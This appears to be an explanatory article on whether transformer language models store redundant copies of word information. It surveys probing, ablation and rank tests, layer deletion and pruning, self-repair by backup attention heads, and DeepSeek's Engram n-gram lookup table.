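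*Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) offers better evidence of repetition. It ranked neurons by their usefulness for identifying sentence structure, then trained classifiers on top-ranked, bottom-ranked or randomly chosen subsets. The results differed very little, so almost any fairly small subset was enough. If two separate subsets each suffice, their information overlaps, but the cause could be either many copies or a pattern spread so widely that any sizable sample reveals it. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) likewise found linguistic information "massively distributed", with fewer neurons handling interjections than nouns and adjectives.

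### Probes that have to use every copy

Tucker and colleagues showed that repetition within a vector can change an experiment's result, using probes trained with dropout, which hides random parts of the vector. One of their test sentences was "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall". BERT should fill the gap with "was" if a new clause starts at "the dog", and with "were" if "the girl and the dog" belong together. They altered the sentence's vectors until a probe detected one structure or the other, then checked whether BERT predicted a different verb.

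Edits made using ordinary probes for a word's depth in the grammatical tree hardly changed the model's predictions. Edits made using dropout probes, which are trained with 40% of their input hidden, had a much larger effect. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions, edits using dropout probes showed that the model used syntax, which earlier work had found no evidence of. In two versions fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the same edits never changed the predicted probabilities by more than 1%, so the method does not always produce an effect.

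All of this concerns syntax, but the method would also work for words. A researcher could train a dropout probe to detect whether a noun is plural, edit the vector for "dog" until the probe detects a plural, and check whether the model continues with "are" instead of "is". Li and Subramani's steering experiment skipped this last step and used the probe to judge the result. If the edit worked with a dropout probe but not with an ordinary one, the layer would have to hold the information in places the ordinary probe did not use. This test would not show whether those places held copies or parts of a distributed code, because a dropout probe uses both.

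### A transformer with named operations

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, devised a test to separate the two. The model has 125 million parameters, 12 layers and unusual feed-forward units. Each unit computes two numbers between 0 and 1, A and B, which measure how strongly two features are present. An intersection unit outputs A × B, meaning "both A and B". A difference unit outputs A × (1 − B), meaning "A but not B". If A is 0.9 and B is 0.8, an intersection unit outputs 0.72 and a difference unit outputs 0.18.

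During training, penalties push A and B toward 0 or 1, so that each feature is clearly absent or present. On their own, these penalties made most of the detectors give the same value for every input, so Oskin added a term that keeps their values varying. The finished model predicts text about as well as an ordinary transformer of the same size.

Silencing any single intersection unit had essentially no effect on the loss (the model's average prediction error), but silencing all of them in every layer raised it by 0.65 nats. The units therefore matter collectively, but this could be because they store copies of the same information or because the information is distributed across them.

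### How the rank test works

Oskin's test removes all the intersection units of one layer and adds back a simplified version of what they contributed. Their contribution at each token is a vector, and a rank-r reconstruction approximates these vectors using only r directions. The test measures how much of the lost performance returns as r increases. The number of directions needed is small if the units copy a few operations many times and large if they form a distributed code.

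In a small example, four units each write to a separate number in the stream, and for simplicity their activations can be negative. The table gives each unit's activation for each word in three possible designs.

| Word | Copies | Distributed code | One unit per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| walked | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 2, 0, 0 |
| jump | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 2, 0 |
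| jumped | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 2 |

In all three designs, the squared activations add up to 16, and each of the four units contributes 4. Suppose the loss rises in proportion to the sum of the squares removed, and removing all four units raises it by 0.8 nats. Silencing one unit then raises the loss by 0.2 nats in every design, so the usual test cannot distinguish them.

If the units are copies, every word's vector lies along the direction (1, 1, 1, 1), so a rank-1 reconstruction restores the full 0.8 nats. In the distributed code, any one direction captures only 4 of the 16, so rank 1 restores 25% of the loss, rank 2 restores 50%, and full recovery requires rank 4.

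The design with one unit per word gives the same percentages as the distributed code, so a high rank isn't enough to show that a code is distributed. A researcher also has to check that no single unit matches an operation. A high rank does rule out a few operations copied across many units, but it doesn't rule out all copying, since giving every word two identical units would leave the rank at 4.

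### Copies in the first layer, distributed codes in the last ones

Oskin made both checks:

| | Layer 0 | Layers 9–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank needed to restore the loss | 4 (restores 95%) | about 256 |
| Best correlation between one unit and an operation | above 0.9 | 0.4–0.7 |
| Units per operation | about 180 | 15–40 |

At layer 0, the intersection units compute a handful of operations, each of which has a single unit that nearly reproduces it. At layers 9 and 10, they compute many operations, and no single unit comes close to reproducing any of them. In between, the rank rises steadily with depth, while what Oskin calls the redundancy factor falls from 183 to 14. The units in the deep layers contribute different parts, so a factor of 14 does not mean there are 14 interchangeable copies.

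Measuring loss can give a very different result from measuring the size of the activity. In every layer, one pattern accounted for 74–90% of the variation in the units' activity, but restoring this pattern alone at layer 10 recovered only 3.7% of the loss. Estimates of redundancy based on variance or correlation, including the 85% figure for BERT, could therefore mostly reflect patterns that hardly affect the predictions.

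There are two reasons for caution about layer 0. Intersection units barely fire in the earliest layers, so a low rank there may partly reflect how little the block does. The difference units also stay in place during the test, and because A × B and A × (1 − B) add up to A, they may make up for some of what the removed units supplied.

### Which features have a unit of their own

To find out which kinds of information the deep layers spread across units, Oskin compared the best single intersection unit at layer 10 with the best linear combination of all the intersection units in that layer. The scores are AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance.

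| Feature of the token | All units combined | Best single unit |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalized word | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Start of a word | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Punctuation | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Digit | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Newline | 0.97 | 1.00 |

One unit does nearly as well as the whole layer on these features, so Oskin concludes that token-level features are localized. The operations that no single unit reproduced were more abstract. The clearest example was spread across 21 units and fired at clause and sentence boundaries, including on "But", "If" and "When".

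The comparison shows that one unit is enough to detect a digit, but other units may also detect digits. Ten copies of a digit detector would give the same score as one, so it would be useful to repeat the test without the best unit. The five features are also broad types of token. Oskin did not test for a lemma, a tense or the identity of a particular word, any of which might be localized or distributed.

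### Training units not to fire together

Oskin also trained versions of the model with a penalty on correlated units:

L = λ / (C(C − 1)) × Σ R_ij²

Here R_ij is the correlation between the activity of detectors i and j (the A and B values), the sum covers all pairs of different detectors among the C in a layer, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Two perfect copies have a correlation of 1, so they get the largest possible penalty.

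| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between detectors | 0.51 | 0.016 |
| Later units that read a given concept | 20.8 | 1.4 |
| Inputs needed to describe a unit | 2.2 | 14.9 |
| Detectors that are decisive and respond to context | 78.7% | 62.2% |
| Accuracy at predicting a passage's last word | 23.2% | 23.9% |

The model's predictions did not get worse, so they evidently did not depend on so many units firing together, at least for text like its training data. Oskin warns that the shared features might matter for unfamiliar combinations of concepts, which these tests did not cover.

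Without the penalty, changing one concept meant editing a group of units that fired together, with a median size of 562, whereas one unit was enough with the penalty. Oskin describes the 562 units as redundant copies, but the group is about three times as large as the highest redundancy factor in any layer. Many of its units may instead respond to related contexts. The penalty also acts on these units, because a "royalty" feature shared by "king" and "queen" is active whenever either one is. The fall in correlation therefore reflects less sharing of features as well as less copying. Repeating the rank test on the penalized model would help separate the two.

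### Duplicate neurons in ordinary models

Oskin argues that ordinary transformers probably have the same structure and that every measurement could be made on them, but the rank results so far come from one training run of one small model. There is also reason to doubt that an ordinary transformer of the same size shares this structure. When the models predicted "than" after "The cat is much bigger", about 1,200 components contributed substantially in the ordinary transformer, compared with about 31 in Oskin's model, or about 15 with the penalty.

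Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, looked for specialized neurons in the last feed-forward layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average, one neuron at a time, and measured the effect on rare tokens. About 1% of the neurons had an unusually strong influence. They found no such group for common tokens.

Capturing 95% of the variation in the rare-token neurons' activity took 72–81% as many dimensions as there were neurons, compared with 82–90% for random groups. If the neurons had been copies, one dimension would have been enough. The rare-token neurons are somewhat coordinated but far from being copies of each other, although this again measures variance, not effect.

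Other researchers look for duplicates among the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to describe a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counted pairs of near-identical features in more than 600 autoencoders. An autoencoder for the very small TinyStories models had up to 147.6 redundant pairs per feature in the worst-affected group. The highest rate for GPT-2 Small was 21.0, and rates were much lower for the larger Pythia and Gemma models. The rates also varied greatly with the autoencoder's design, so some of the duplicates probably come from the autoencoder and not from the language model.

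The clearest case of duplicate neurons comes from Llama 3.1 8B. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) searched ten million prompts for neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. One group of six neurons makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model predicts "essential", but without the six neurons it predicts "crucial".

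They silenced all the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers, except four that are important for many kinds of text, and tried every subset of the six on 100 prompts. The table shows the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the intact model's, which is zero when the predictions are the same.

| Neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
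| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All but those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| The one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All but those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 can supply most of the knowledge about "an" by itself, but removing it has little effect if the others remain. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", meaning that the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another. The pair in layers 5 and 12 can supply most of the same knowledge, though it shares no weights with the layer 14 neuron. This fits the definition of a stored duplicate better than the two GPT-2 heads that both link "sap" to "iens", because here the researchers ran the ablation. However, the six neurons are all in different layers, so the repetition is across layers, not within one.

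Some groups are concentrated in fewer layers. Eight neurons that detect the adverb ending "-ly" are all in the first two layers, so at least one layer holds four or more of them. Nine that detect the plural "-s" are spread over seven layers, and without them the model continues "some NGOs" as if the noun were singular. A neuron in such a group is not necessarily replaceable. Removing one neuron from a group that copies names from earlier in the text raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. All the groups together explained part of the prediction for only 10.3% of prompts, so they don't show how most of the model's word knowledge is arranged.

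In rare cases, a whole model depends on a few neurons. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that silencing three neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model destroyed its ability to produce language. The damage extended to every task tested, so these neurons evidently support the computation as a whole rather than storing particular words.

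## Does removing a layer reveal a spare copy?

Silencing an entire layer can give as ambiguous a result as silencing a single unit. If the model still treats "walked" as a past tense, it might have a second copy of that information elsewhere, but it might not, as an example with only two components shows.

### Two components and one word feature

Suppose components A and B are in different layers, and each outputs 1 when the current verb is in the past tense. A later component combines the two signals and outputs 1 if the model treats "walked" as past and 0 if it doesn't.

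If the later component needs only one of the signals, removing A or B alone changes nothing because the other still supplies the tense. Removing both destroys the output, and restoring either one repairs it. If the later component needs both signals, removing A alone destroys the output, and also removing B does no further damage. Restoring only one then doesn't repair the output. The later component could also add the signals, with each supplying half of the output.

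| Change in the output | Either is enough | Both are needed | Each supplies half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall after removing one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fall after removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rise after restoring one | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Removing both components has the same effect in every case, so joint removal is informative only when compared with the single removals. When either component is enough, the joint damage (1) is greater than the sum of the separate damages (0). When both are needed, the joint damage is less than the sum (2).

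Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these three arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates. They show that removal can miss parts of an OR gate, while restoration can miss parts of an AND gate. Restoration means activation patching from the original run into a run on an altered text, such as one with "walk" instead of "walked". Most methods for tracing a network's computations rely on removal. A method that deletes components one at a time will drop whichever of A and B it tests first, because that loss makes no difference, and keep the other, because the output now depends on it.

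Even if A and B form an OR gate, the model may still store the tense only once. Both could take it from the same row of the embedding table and pass it on by separate routes. A stricter test would erase the tense from the vectors that A and B receive, preserve as much of the rest of the word's identity as possible, and check whether either component can still supply the tense from its own weights.

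### Deleting and swapping layers

Most single layers can be removed with surprisingly little harm. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial in its test, and that deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) reports a larger set of experiments on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each experiment either deleted a layer, so that the residual stream skipped it, or swapped two neighboring layers. Without retraining, the models typically kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and models with more layers were more robust.

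The first layer was again the exception. Deleting or swapping it left the models with little confidence in any next token. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer extends the embedding table. In Pythia, attention and the feed-forward part run in parallel, so the first layer's feed-forward part receives only the current token and can add information only about that token.

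They propose that models process text in four overlapping stages:

| Stage | Proposed role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joining nearby tokens into words and names | Attention concentrates on the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Building up features from the context | Probes improve, but the predicted next token hardly does |
| Prediction ensembling | Turning features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common halfway up and peak at about 85% of the depth |
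| Residual sharpening | Clearing away features and candidates that are no longer useful | Neurons that lower probabilities outnumber those that raise them |

Lad and colleagues attribute the robustness of the middle layers partly to the residual stream, which lets a network work like a group of shallower networks whose contributions add up. The stream also offers a simpler explanation for why word knowledge survives. If the early layers have already assembled "northeastern", the word stays in the stream when a middle layer is deleted, so the remaining layers still receive it without any other layer having to store a spare copy.

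The swaps are some evidence against complete spare copies. A swap keeps all the weights and changes only their order, and in the middle layers it did less damage than deletion. The deleted layer must therefore have contributed something that the remaining layers did not fully replace.

### Layers that pruning removes

Engineers delete layers from models to reduce the computation needed to run them, a practice called depth pruning. Two studies from 2024 made it popular. In *ShortGPT*, Men and colleagues ranked layers by the cosine similarity between the vectors that enter and leave them, reasoning that a layer is dispensable if it barely changes its input. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although performance in math suffered. *Does the VGGT Family Need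 All Its Layers?* (Zhang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) reports that such studies of language models often find the removable layers in the middle-to-late part of the network.

A layer that changes the stream very little may still add something that no other layer adds, so a low rank in this test does not make it a duplicate. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) investigated what the later layers contribute by skipping one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school math problems and measuring how much the output of each subsequent layer changed.

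Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed what later layers computed much less than skipping one in the first half, but the late layers were just as important for predicting the next token. Skipping a late layer only at earlier positions had almost no effect at later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the second half of the model mainly refines the current prediction, in steps that depend little on one another. If the same holds for ordinary text, any information about "walked" that is used at later positions must be available by about the middle of the model.

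They also trained linear maps to predict the activity of a deeper Qwen model from that of a shallower one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more, smaller steps. Removing one of these steps does little damage even if no other layer repeats it.

Which layers can be removed also depends on what the engineer wants to preserve. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) pruned three models with about 8 billion parameters using two criteria. One selected the layers whose removal raised perplexity on web text the least. The other tried to preserve the models' preference for correct answers to commonsense questions. The perplexity criterion mostly selected a continuous block of middle-to-late layers, while the question criterion selected more scattered ones. The table shows the average perplexity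 on three sets of text after removing seven layers with the simplest search method.

| Model | Intact | Layers chosen by perplexity | Layers chosen by questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.2 | 19.4 | 40.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 | 21.0 | 166.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.6 | 25.4 | 7,164.9 |

Removing layers chosen by their effect on question answering lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on six question-answering tests from 75.9% to 62.5% and raised its perplexity sixteenfold. Layers that contribute little to choosing an answer can evidently be essential for predicting ordinary text. Removing layers chosen by perplexity still roughly doubled the perplexity of the two Llama models, so those layers were not spare either.

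Kim and colleagues conclude that redundancy is not a fixed property of a trained network. They changed the objective and the text at the same time, so their comparison can't show which mattered more. They also used only 64 text samples for each choice and a single random seed. But the main lesson also applies to words. For example, a layer could be dispensable for recognizing a word's lemma but essential for recognizing its tense.

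Kim and colleagues also point out that the damage from removing several layers together generally does not equal the sum of the damage from removing each alone, because each removal changes the input to the layers after it. A joint effect larger than the sum may therefore mean that later layers received unfamiliar input, not that either layer could compensate for the other's removal. In models that reconstruct 3D scenes from images, however, Zhang and colleagues could closely predict the joint damage from deleting two groups of layers by adding the damage from deleting each group, as in an ADDER gate. Most of the removable layers in those models were early.

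### Heads that compensate

The tests so far treat the rest of the network as fixed, but other components can change their output after a removal and make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

The classic example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of GPT-2 Small. One prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". Three attention heads in the later layers, called name movers, copy the correct name to the final position. Removing all three reduced the margin between the two names' logits (the model's raw scores for possible next tokens) by only 5%, because other heads, now called backup name movers, contributed more.

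Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) repeated the removal and found a somewhat larger drop, from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups together with the name movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, which is the pattern of an OR gate. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal output, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups caused part of the repair.

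One way to find backups without knowing them in advance is to rank heads by how much more damage removing each one does once the name movers are gone. This ranking identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that tested only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not expose the backups. On other tasks, the ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of about 0.12.

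The backup heads copy the word "Mary" from the sentence, just as the name movers do, rather than holding a second copy of it. Both sets of heads therefore use information that the residual stream already carries. The model may, however, store the name-copying skill twice. Rushing and Nanda report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) that the backup heads also copy names in some ordinary texts, and that they begin to do so in the Mary example when they receive the activity that the name movers normally receive.

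A similar effect occurs between whole attention layers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-type model using factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced one attention layer's output with its output for other prompts. In one example, doing this to layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the original answer. This compensation is usually only partial.

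Dropout, which is used to train some networks, randomly turns off parts of the network during training and could teach it to keep backups. Lad and colleagues suspect that dropout makes GPT-2 more robust than Pythia. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so dropout can't be the only cause.

### Backup, normalization or released suppression

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text by removing one attention head at a time from models of several families. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the 0.3 difference as self-repair. Self-repair was common among heads in later layers but varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

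Part of the effect comes from normalization, which rescales the stream by its overall size before the model calculates its predictions. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which one head supplies 0.5. Removing the head leaves 9.5. If the rescaling then amplifies everything by 2%, the logit becomes 9.69, a fall of only 0.31, although no other component has changed its output. In Pythia-160M, no attention head or feed-forward part follows the last layer's heads, so any self-repair after removing one of them must come from normalization. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalization explains 30% of the self-repair they measured.

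Removing one component can also stop a later one from suppressing the answer. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a token's logit and, in response, a later one subtracts 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Without the early component, the later one subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This looks like a repair of 0.7 but involves no backup. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave this way. The GPT-2 Small circuit also includes such heads, which normally lower the logits of names that other heads are copying. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) tested 240 combinations of removed heads on this task and reproduced the backup effect, but the strongest interaction was between the name movers and these suppressing heads.

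Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the three explanations with an exact accounting formula:

H = D − R − B − N

Here D is the removed heads' direct contribution to the margin, and H is the loss that remains in the output. R is the suppression that other heads release, B is the net increase in the contributions of all other components, and N is the effect of normalization. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads that retrieve names produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from other components, 0.32 from released suppression and about 0.14 from normalization.

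Comparing Pythia models of different sizes, they found that self-repair was much weaker in the largest one:

| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal suppression, as a share of the margin | 25% | 5% |
| Loss remaining after released suppression | 27% | nearly 90% |
| Share of that remainder offset by other attention heads | about 80% | about 9% |
| Final change in the margin after a loss of 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.38 |

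(The third row shows measurements after a somewhat larger loss, about 0.8.) Small models appear to have more spare capacity, but much of the difference arises because they have more suppression to release. Results from GPT-2 Small may therefore exaggerate the amount of repair that larger models can do.

By contrast, *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports that the smallest group of heads whose removal destroys a capability grew from one or two in small models early in training to three in larger, more fully trained ones. Both results can be true, because a larger model may have more heads working in parallel on a task and still recover a smaller share of the lost performance when several of them are removed.

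In Gupta and colleagues' formula, B includes every component except the removed heads and the known suppressing heads. This means a feed-forward neuron that stops suppressing the answer counts as backup, so B probably overstates how much of the repair comes from true backups.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that self-repair is mostly the release of opposition already present in the intact model. They had four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of simply deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much later components contributed to the correct verdict:

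E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ measures how strongly a component responds to the signal, and "own" is its contribution when the signal is absent. Of the 81 components tested, 68 responded roughly linearly, whereas a backup that switches on only when the signal fails should stay flat at first and then rise. In 52 of these 68, γ was negative, so the component contributed more to the correct verdict as the signal weakened. One Gemma neuron's contribution went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the signal weakened and then reversed.

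This is good evidence against a hidden switch, at least for this task. It is weaker evidence against backups, because a negative slope only means that a component contributes more as the signal weakens. A component that already supports the answer and gradually contributes more also has a negative slope. In Gong and colleagues' measurements, the GPT-2 Small backups fit that description, since their combined direct contribution was positive before the removal and tripled after it.

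Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The difference may come from the method, since deleting a signal usually shrinks the residual stream, while reversing it doesn't necessarily do so. Gong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the backup heads when they held normalization fixed and found that their ranking identified the backups even more accurately.

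Components often oppose each other even in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between neighbors. The later layer also adjusted its correction to the strength of the earlier layer's output. Deleting a layer in these models may therefore also remove the need for the next layer's correction, which would make the deletion look less harmful. This can't be the whole explanation for robustness, because GPT-2 tolerates layer deletion well but doesn't show the pattern.

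### Few tests on words

Almost all of these experiments measured overall prediction, factual answers, or the choice between two names in a sentence. Few studies have combined single removal, joint removal and restoration to test how models store the identity, inflection or spelling of words.

*From Tokens to Words* reports the closest experiment for word identity, which removed every feed-forward output resembling the whole word. Without separate results for each output, we can't tell whether the outputs act as an OR gate or an AND gate. Shilov and colleagues' test of the six neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose a suitable word after "an" is more informative because it covered every subset. But those neurons store a pattern about which words can follow "an", not the identity or meaning of a particular word.

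Evidence on inflection is indirect. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) divided the layers of Llama 3.1 8B into eight groups of four and disturbed 1% of the neurons in each layer of a group. Disturbing early groups caused far more errors than disturbing later ones, especially in subject-verb agreement, as in "the dogs are". The later layers evidently could not fully make up for the early damage. However, agreement depends on finding the subject as well as on knowing that "dogs" is plural, so the errors don't show which of the two abilities the model lost.

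*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing inflection itself. It ablated groups of features associated with the past tense, capitalization and first letter of verbs such as "hide", and measured how the predicted next token changed. Each ablation targeted one property at a time. Testing for a duplicate would require finding two groups of features that each supply the past tense, then removing them separately and together.

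*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) silenced the 100 most influential neurons for each letter position while Llama 3 8B spelled words. Accuracy fell only modestly for the first two letters but considerably more from the third onward. The study suggests that neurons for early positions mainly extract information already in the embeddings, whereas those for later positions rely more on context. If so, the model may still be able to spell the first letters because other neurons can extract the same information from the embedding row. This would be another case of several routes to one stored entry, but the neurons for the first letters could also simply be less specialized. Removing the first letters from the embedding row, with those neurons active and then silenced, would help distinguish the two explanations.

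## Do models with a separate word table keep the same information in their other layers?

To test for a spare copy, a researcher has to know where the original is. This is hard in an ordinary model, because nobody knows in advance which layers hold the link between "northeastern" and its meaning. In a model with an n-gram table, the table's location is known, so anyone with the weights can disable it and see what the backbone (the ordinary layers around it) can still do.

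The result is hard to interpret without a plain model, which has the same backbone but never had a table. Suppose that researchers ask each model for the meanings of 100 rare words. These are invented numbers of correct answers for three ways in which the table and the backbone could be related:

| The table | Plain model | Model with its table | Same model, table silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces backbone storage | 60 | 60 | 30 |
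| Adds to it | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Repeats it | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If the word table replaces storage in the backbone, the backbone has not learned some words it would have learned without the table. If the table adds to that storage, the backbone stores as much as the plain model and the table supplies further words. If the table repeats what the backbone stores, the model stores the same information twice. An empty table would produce the same scores as a duplicate, so this third case needs a further check. A single table can also do all three for different words.

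### One phrase through Engram

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced its n-gram table, Engram, in January 2026. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary transformers use up several early layers assembling fixed expressions that a lookup could supply in one step. Engram has entries for sequences of two and three tokens. For example, if each word in "Princess of Wales" is one token, then at "Wales" the model looks up "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".

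Engram first merges variants of the same token, so "Wales" and "wales", with or without a space in front, all get the same number. This makes the 128,000-token vocabulary 23% smaller for the lookup. The backbone still has its full embedding table, so it can tell the variants apart.

Engram then takes the sequences that end at the current position, "of wales" and "princess of wales". There are far too many possible sequences for each to have its own row, so a hash function converts each sequence into a row number. In a simplified version with a vocabulary of ten tokens, "of" could be number 2 and "wales" number 7, so the pair reads as 27. In a table with 11 rows, the row number is the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 5. The unrelated pair 38 also leaves a remainder of 5, so the two pairs collide, meaning they share a row. In a second table with 13 rows, the remainders are 1 and 12,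 so the pairs have separate rows. Engram uses a more elaborate hash function and eight tables for each sequence length, so two sequences that collide in one table will usually have different rows in the others.

The lookup returns 16 rows, which Engram joins end to end into one vector, e. This vector is the same whenever "princess of wales" occurs. Two learned matrices turn it into a value v = W_V e, which is what the table can contribute, and a key k = W_K e, which helps determine how much of the value to use. The gate α is a number between 0 and 1:

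α = σ(RMSNorm(h) · RMSNorm(k) / √d)

Here h is the residual stream at "Wales", d is the number of values in it, RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard length, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Ignoring any learned scaling in RMSNorm, the expression in parentheses equals √d times the cosine similarity of h and k. With d = 2,560, as in DeepSeek's main experiment, a similarity of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.93, and −0.05 gives 0.07. A slightly negative similarity is therefore enough to block most of a retrieved vector that doesn't fit the context.

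Finally, Engram adds αv to the residual stream, along with a small term that mixes in neighboring positions. The layer's attention and feed-forward parts then run as usual, and the stream carries a copy of the table's contribution forward.

The main model, Engram-27B, has 30 layers and four parallel residual streams, each with its own gate. It uses Engram at Layers 2 and 15. A released model uses a much larger version, which has 196 billion table parameters divided evenly between two layers and also covers four-token sequences (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). The design gives every sequence, such as "Princess of Wales", rows in two separate sets of tables, although training may put different information in each.

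Putting the table in a second layer seems to matter little. When Cheng and colleagues divided a fixed number of table parameters between two layers of a smaller model, the loss fell only from 1.770 to 1.768. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), which describes a similar table in an Alibaba model, reports no consistent benefit from a second location, and the final design uses only one.

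### What the backbone can do without its table

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram-27B with a model that had the same total number of parameters but no table. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many feed-forward parts, called experts, and each token uses only a few. The comparison model has 72 such experts per layer. Engram-27B has 55 and uses the remaining parameters for a 5.7-billion-parameter table. Engram-27B scored higher on most tests, including general reasoning (55.9% against 50.9% on the BBH test). The difference was small on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall (50.7% against 48.8%).

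The researchers then set the table's output to zero in the trained model. The model kept 81–93% of its performance on reading comprehension but only 29–44% on factual knowledge. The largest drop was on TriviaQA, where its score fell to about 15%, or 29% of the original. The comparison model scored more than three times as high, and even a model with no experts and only 4.1 billion parameters, trained on the same text, scored 33.0%. This is the pattern expected if the table replaced information in the backbone. With its table, Engram-27B does about as well on trivia as the comparison model, but its backbone alone appears to store much less of this knowledge than a backbone that never had a table.

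However, Cheng and colleagues caution that the model never ran without its table during training. The later layers had learned to work with the table's contribution, so the backbone may hold facts that it could not retrieve once the table was removed. The reading scores are a partial check, since general damage would have lowered them too. But factual recall may be easier to disrupt than reading, because it depends on every step from the name to the fact, whereas a reading question comes with a passage that contains the answer. Self-repair could cause the opposite error, because later layers that compensate for the missing table would make it look less important than it is.

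One way around the problem would be to disable the table for a random part of the training text, so that the backbone learns to work without it. Another would be to retrain the model briefly with the table disabled, on text that contains none of the tested facts. If its answers recovered, the backbone must already have stored the facts.

### Common phrases and rare names

In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) turned off the word tables of two released models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. PopQA asks about obscure people and works, TriviaQA and NQ-open ask more general factual questions, and CMMLU is a Chinese exam covering many subjects.

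| Test | DeepSeek, intact | Points lost | Qwen, intact | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 52.4% | 36.8 | 39.6% | 12.9 |
| TriviaQA | 82.8% | 14.4 | 75.4% | 9.7 |
| NQ-open | 32.7% | 9.3 | 32.9% | 5.2 |
| CMMLU | 89.5% | 8.1 | 88.8% | 4.5 |

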